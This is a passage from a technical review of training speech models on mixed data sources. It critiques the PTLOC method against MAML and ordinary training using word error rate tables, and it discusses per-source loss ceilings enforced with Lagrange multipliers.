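MAML's advantage over ordinary training depends on where the tasks' minima are. Suppose the hard tasks' minima have variance r around their centre, which is a distance R from the centre of the easy tasks' minima. If the hard tasks are much harder than the easy ones and there is plenty of data for adaptation, the excess loss after one step is about 1 + R²/r times higher with ordinary training than with MAML, or about ten times when R = 3 and r = 1. If the hard tasks' minima are widely scattered, no starting point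 is close to all of them and the advantage largely disappears.

A source can be hard in this sense even if it has plenty of data and a low loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect that PTLOC will specifically help small or badly served sources. In Collins and colleagues' image experiments, adaptation during training did not make up for a very small share of the mixture. MAML beat ordinary training by 9.3 percentage points on new hard tasks when half of the training tasks were hard, but by only 3.6 points when 1% were.

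Cui and colleagues point out that PTLOC, unlike MAML, needs no labels and uses the same training data at both levels. MAML normally adapts on one set of examples and measures the loss on another. Using the same data for both changes what the method optimises. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) shows that for small steps, MAML combines ordinary joint training with a term that aligns the gradients of different batches from the same task, which improves generalisation within the task.

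If PTLOC uses a single batch for both levels, as its algorithm suggests, that term becomes the squared length of the batch's own gradient. The update then approximately minimises

Lᵢ − (α/2) |∇Lᵢ|².

PTLOC favours parameters from which a step on a batch quickly lowers the loss on that batch, whether or not the step helps on other data from the source. It also does nothing to align the gradients of different sources, so it may accept distant minima where Nexus would favour close ones.

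### Error rates on English speech

In their main experiment, Cui and colleagues pre-trained a 70-million-parameter model on the five English sources mentioned at the start: audiobooks from the Librispeech corpus, meetings, dictation (450 hours), broadcast news (420 hours) and British English (183 hours). They used BEST-RQ, a masked-prediction task. A fixed random procedure assigns one of 256 codes to each stretch of sound, and the model predicts the codes of the masked stretches.

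They then fine-tuned it separately for five tasks and measured word error rates (WERs) on seven test sets. PTLOC started from the ordinary model. They repeated the sequence three times, starting each stage from the previous stage's model. All PTLOC models in the table use K = 1.

| Test set | Ordinary, round 1 | PTLOC, round 1 | Ordinary, round 2 | PTLOC, round 2 | Ordinary, round 3 | PTLOC, round 3 |
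|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality | 22.0 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 15.6 |
| Accented, Asian | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| Accented, Latin | 17.8 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Australian | 35.2 | 24.6 | 28.4 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 21.3 |
| British | 27.9 | 24.0 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| Librispeech, clean | 12.4 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Librispeech, other | 24.5 | 22.7 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 18.2 |

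After one round, the WER fell from 22.0% to 18.5% on hospitality speech and from 35.2% to 24.6% on Australian English. The other improvements were about 5% to 14% in relative terms. After three rounds, the relative improvement over the first ordinary model was between 15% and 40% on every test set. PTLOC beat the ordinary model it started from in all 21 comparisons.

The paper's single-source baseline is direct evidence that pre-training on a mixture can worsen performance on one of its sources. When Cui and colleagues pre-trained on the 860 hours of Librispeech alone, the WERs on the two Librispeech test sets were 7.4% and 20.1%. Adding the other four sources raised them to 12.4% and 24.5%, even though the model still had the same Librispeech data.

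Three rounds of PTLOC undid only part of this damage on the clean test set, where the final WER of 9.4% is 2.0 points above the single-source result. On the harder test set, the final WER of 18.2% is 1.9 points below the single-source result. A developer who needed only clean audiobook speech would therefore have done better with the simplest option, pre-training on less data, than with all six training stages.

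### Longer training and other explanations

Cui and colleagues compare PTLOC with a model that had much less training. The first ordinary model trained for 80 epochs, or passes over the data, and PTLOC then added 60 more. With K = 1, PTLOC also computes two gradients for every batch, so one round takes about as much computation as 80 + 2 × 60 = 200 ordinary epochs. Three rounds take about as much as 600 epochs, or 7.5 times the baseline. The paper doesn't include an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation.

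The later ordinary rounds give some idea of how much the model gains from longer training. On British English and both Librispeech test sets, the two ordinary rounds that followed PTLOC account for about 40% of the total improvement. On clean Librispeech, the second ordinary round lowered the WER by 1.2 points, more than the first PTLOC round did. The first ordinary model was evidently not fully trained for these tests.

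On Hospitality and Australian English, by contrast, both ordinary rounds raised the WER, and PTLOC lowered it again each time. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain this. However, these are the smallest test sets, with 1.2 and 1.3 hours of speech, and the paper reports only one result for each model.

PTLOC may also have changed the mixture weights. Its algorithm averages one gradient per source, and Cui and colleagues made each source's batch size roughly proportional to its amount of data so that every source had about the same number of batches. If their program averages the loss within each batch, as is common, all five sources get equal weight, regardless of their size. Some of the benefit could therefore come from more even weights rather than from the local steps.

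The local steps may have been too small to have much effect. The algorithm is written with plain gradient descent, and at the local learning rate of 0.0001, a step would change the gradient by 10% only in directions with a curvature of 1,000. But Cui and colleagues state that they used AdamW for all training, and if that includes the local steps, AdamW's rescaling could make them much larger. Taking three local steps instead of one made almost no difference on most tests and raised the WER on Australian English from 24.6% to 26.9%.

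A fair control would continue ordinary training from the same model, with the same source weights and the same number of gradient computations. The difference between the resulting model and PTLOC would then be due to the local steps.

The paper doesn't report per-source losses, so even a clear win in such a test would leave them unknown. They matter because, as in the two-source example, the loss on one source can rise sharply while performance after adaptation improves. Only British English and Librispeech occur in both pre-training and the tests. The paper has no results for meetings, the source with the least data, whose poor representation a low averaged loss could most easily hide.

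Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, ran a related experiment on text, keeping the data and the training budget fixed. They pre-trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on about 10.8 billion tokens from ten sources. They trained on several consecutive batches from one source, moved the shared model only part of the way towards the result, and then continued with another source.

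Moving 60% or 80% of the way worked better than moving the whole way, whatever the number of consecutive batches. But ordinary training on shuffled, mixed batches beat every version. This suggests that mixing sources works better than training on one at a time when the shared model itself has to do well on all of them. The results don't show whether PTLOC achieves its own goal, because Baumann and colleagues visited the sources one after another and measured the shared model's average loss without further adaptation.

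### Results on new languages

For a multilingual test, Cui and colleagues pre-trained a model with 59 million parameters on 357 hours of English speech, 180 hours of French and 119 hours of Dutch. They fine-tuned it on one or two hours of speech in each of four other languages. The table shows the word error rates.

| Stage | Turkish | Swedish | Tamil | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, round 1 | 41.6 | 52.1 | 72.2 | 57.9 |
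| PTLOC, round 1 | 40.2 | 51.3 | 71.6 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary, round 2 | 39.9 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 56.8 |
| PTLOC, round 2 | 38.2 | 48.9 | 70.7 | 56.1 |
| Ordinary, round 3 | 38.1 | 48.5 | 70.3 | 56.0 |
| PTLOC, round 3 | 37.6 | 47.8 | 70.1 | 55.2 |

The relative improvements after three rounds range from 2.9% for Tamil to 9.6% for Turkish, much less than for English speech. Every stage lowered the error on every language with either method, so longer training helped here too. But most of the improvement came from the PTLOC stages, which account for 3.6 of the 4.0 points on Turkish and 1.6 of the 2.1 points on Tamil. PTLOC stages outnumbered further ordinary ones three to two, but that alone doesn't explain such a large difference.

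None of the four test languages was in the pre-training data, so the experiment measures transfer to new languages. It can't show whether PTLOC protected Dutch, the smallest source, from English. Testing that would require fine-tuning the same models on English, French and Dutch and comparing them with models pre-trained on each language alone.

### A ceiling with its own multiplier

A ceiling constrains the unadapted model directly. The developer chooses a highest acceptable loss εᵢ for each source, and training has to solve

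min_θ L(θ) subject to Lᵢ(θ) ≤ εᵢ for every source i,

where L is the averaged loss. The standard approach gives each source a multiplier λᵢ, which starts at zero and can't become negative. The model minimises the Lagrangian,

L(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Lᵢ(θ) − εᵢ),

while the multipliers follow the rule

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η (Lᵢ(θ) − εᵢ)),

with a step size η. A multiplier rises as long as its source is above the ceiling and falls when the source is below it. In each model update, source i has a total weight of wᵢ + λᵢ, so training still minimises a weighted sum of losses, but the weights now respond to the ceilings.

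In the two-source example, ordinary training leaves source 1 with a loss of 0.405. The table shows the effect of limiting that loss to 0.32 with η = 5, assuming the model reaches the minimum of the Lagrangian after every update of the multiplier.

| Multiplier updates | Multiplier | θ | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.829 | 0.344 | 0.131 |
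| 2 | 0.545 | 0.812 | 0.329 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.805 | 0.324 | 0.171 |
| Limit | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.180 |

The mean loss rises only from 0.225 to 0.250, and training stops shifting weight once source 1's loss falls to its ceiling. Group DRO would continue to θ = 0.75, where both losses are 0.281. Ceilings can differ between sources, so a source with a high irreducible loss can be given a higher ceiling and need not keep gaining weight indefinitely. A developer could set each ceiling slightly above the loss of a model trained on that source alone.

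If the ceilings are incompatible, as they would be here with a ceiling of 0.10 on source 2, both multipliers eventually grow without limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend watching for this, because a multiplier that never stops growing often means the model can't satisfy its constraint.

Ramirez and colleagues mainly argue that fixed weights are a poor substitute for constraints. A fixed weight sets how much a change in one loss counts relative to a change in another. The developer learns only after training which loss that weight produces, so finding a suitable one can take many runs. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. When the same 20 values were used as step sizes for a multiplier,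 15 came within a percentage point.

In other problems, no fixed weight works. One example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, with the condition that sin x is at most 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, but minimising cos x + c sin x gives x = π/2 for every weight c below 1 and x = 0 for every c above 1. The first violates the condition, and the second satisfies it but makes cos x larger than necessary. Neural networks can have losses of this kind, and it is hard to tell in advance whether any fixed weight gives the best solution for a given ceiling.

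In the cosine example, the simple multiplier updates above don't converge without an extra damping term. With real data, the updates use noisy estimates from small batches, and the multipliers may oscillate. A model can also meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. As with Group DRO, this is most serious for a small source that the model memorises, so that source's multiplier should depend on a held-out loss rather than the training loss.

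*Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate constraint and multiplier for each training example, rather than for each source. Doing this in pre-training would avoid having to decide where one source ends and another begins. However, some pre-training passages are far less predictable than others, so using the same loss ceiling for every example would be impossible to meet on some and too lenient on others.

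### Ceilings in speech experiments

The closest speech example comes from some of the same researchers as PTLOC. Saif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Soups*, trained single models to transcribe five languages and translate four of them into English. One of their methods minimises the supervised losses for all languages and tasks, subject to the condition that

L_self(θ) − min L_self ≤ ε,

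where L_self is the self-supervised loss. The condition is meant to keep the model's general speech features intact while it learns the supervised tasks. It sets one ceiling on the pooled self-supervised loss, so it can't protect any single language.

The training procedure doesn't enforce even this ceiling directly. It adds the self-supervised loss to the objective with a penalty weight that starts at zero and rises by 0.02 per epoch, whether or not the model meets the condition, and the threshold ε doesn't appear in the update. For the supervised losses, the algorithm chooses weights that minimize the length of the combined gradient, which gives a direction that lowers all of these losses if one exists. In the two-parabola example, no such direction exists between the two minima, so this rule alone wouldn't choose between them.

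The table shows average word error rates for three models.

| Method | 83M parameters | 150M parameters | Whisper-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 25.3 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| All losses on one level | 24.6 | 19.7 | 15.6 |
| Self-supervised loss as a constraint | 24.0 | 19.2 | 14.7 |
| Recognition and translation also on separate levels | 23.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |

Treating the self-supervised loss as a constraint lowered the error by 0.5 to 0.9 points compared with putting all losses on one level. Since both methods weight the losses, this shows that steadily raising the weight on the self-supervised loss worked better than using an automatically chosen weight. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding a ceiling.

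Saif and colleagues also tried raising the penalties more slowly, by 0.002 per epoch instead of 0.02, in the version with recognition on a lower level than translation. The 83M model's word error rate rose from 23.6% to 25.5%, slightly worse than without any of these methods. Its translation score improved from 24.6 to 25.3 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The rate of increase therefore set the balance between the two tasks, much as Ramirez and colleagues would expect of a penalty weight.

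*FERERO* (Chen, Saif and colleagues, 2024) placed explicit constraints on the losses when fine-tuning a speech model with about 64.5 million parameters on English and Chinese. The self-supervised loss had to be at most 1.2, and the Chinese CTC loss had to be exactly 0.5 higher than the English one. The algorithm responds to how much each constraint is currently violated. Constrained fine-tuning gave word error rates of 5.4% for English and 4.9% for Chinese, compared with 6.8% and 5.9% when the same starting model was fine-tuned on a weighted sum of the losses.

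Both languages improved, and the gap between them shrank from 0.9 to 0.5 points. However, a model could keep a fixed difference between the two losses and still perform poorly in both languages, so this requirement differs from a ceiling on each loss. The target of 0.5 also shows that CTC losses correspond only loosely to errors, because it requires a higher loss on Chinese, which has the lower error rate.

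Neither of these studies sets a separate limit on the self-supervised loss of each source, and PTLOC sets no loss limits at all. To test this approach directly, researchers could set a limit for each language or recording condition during pre-training, report which limits the model met on held-out data, and probe the resulting features.
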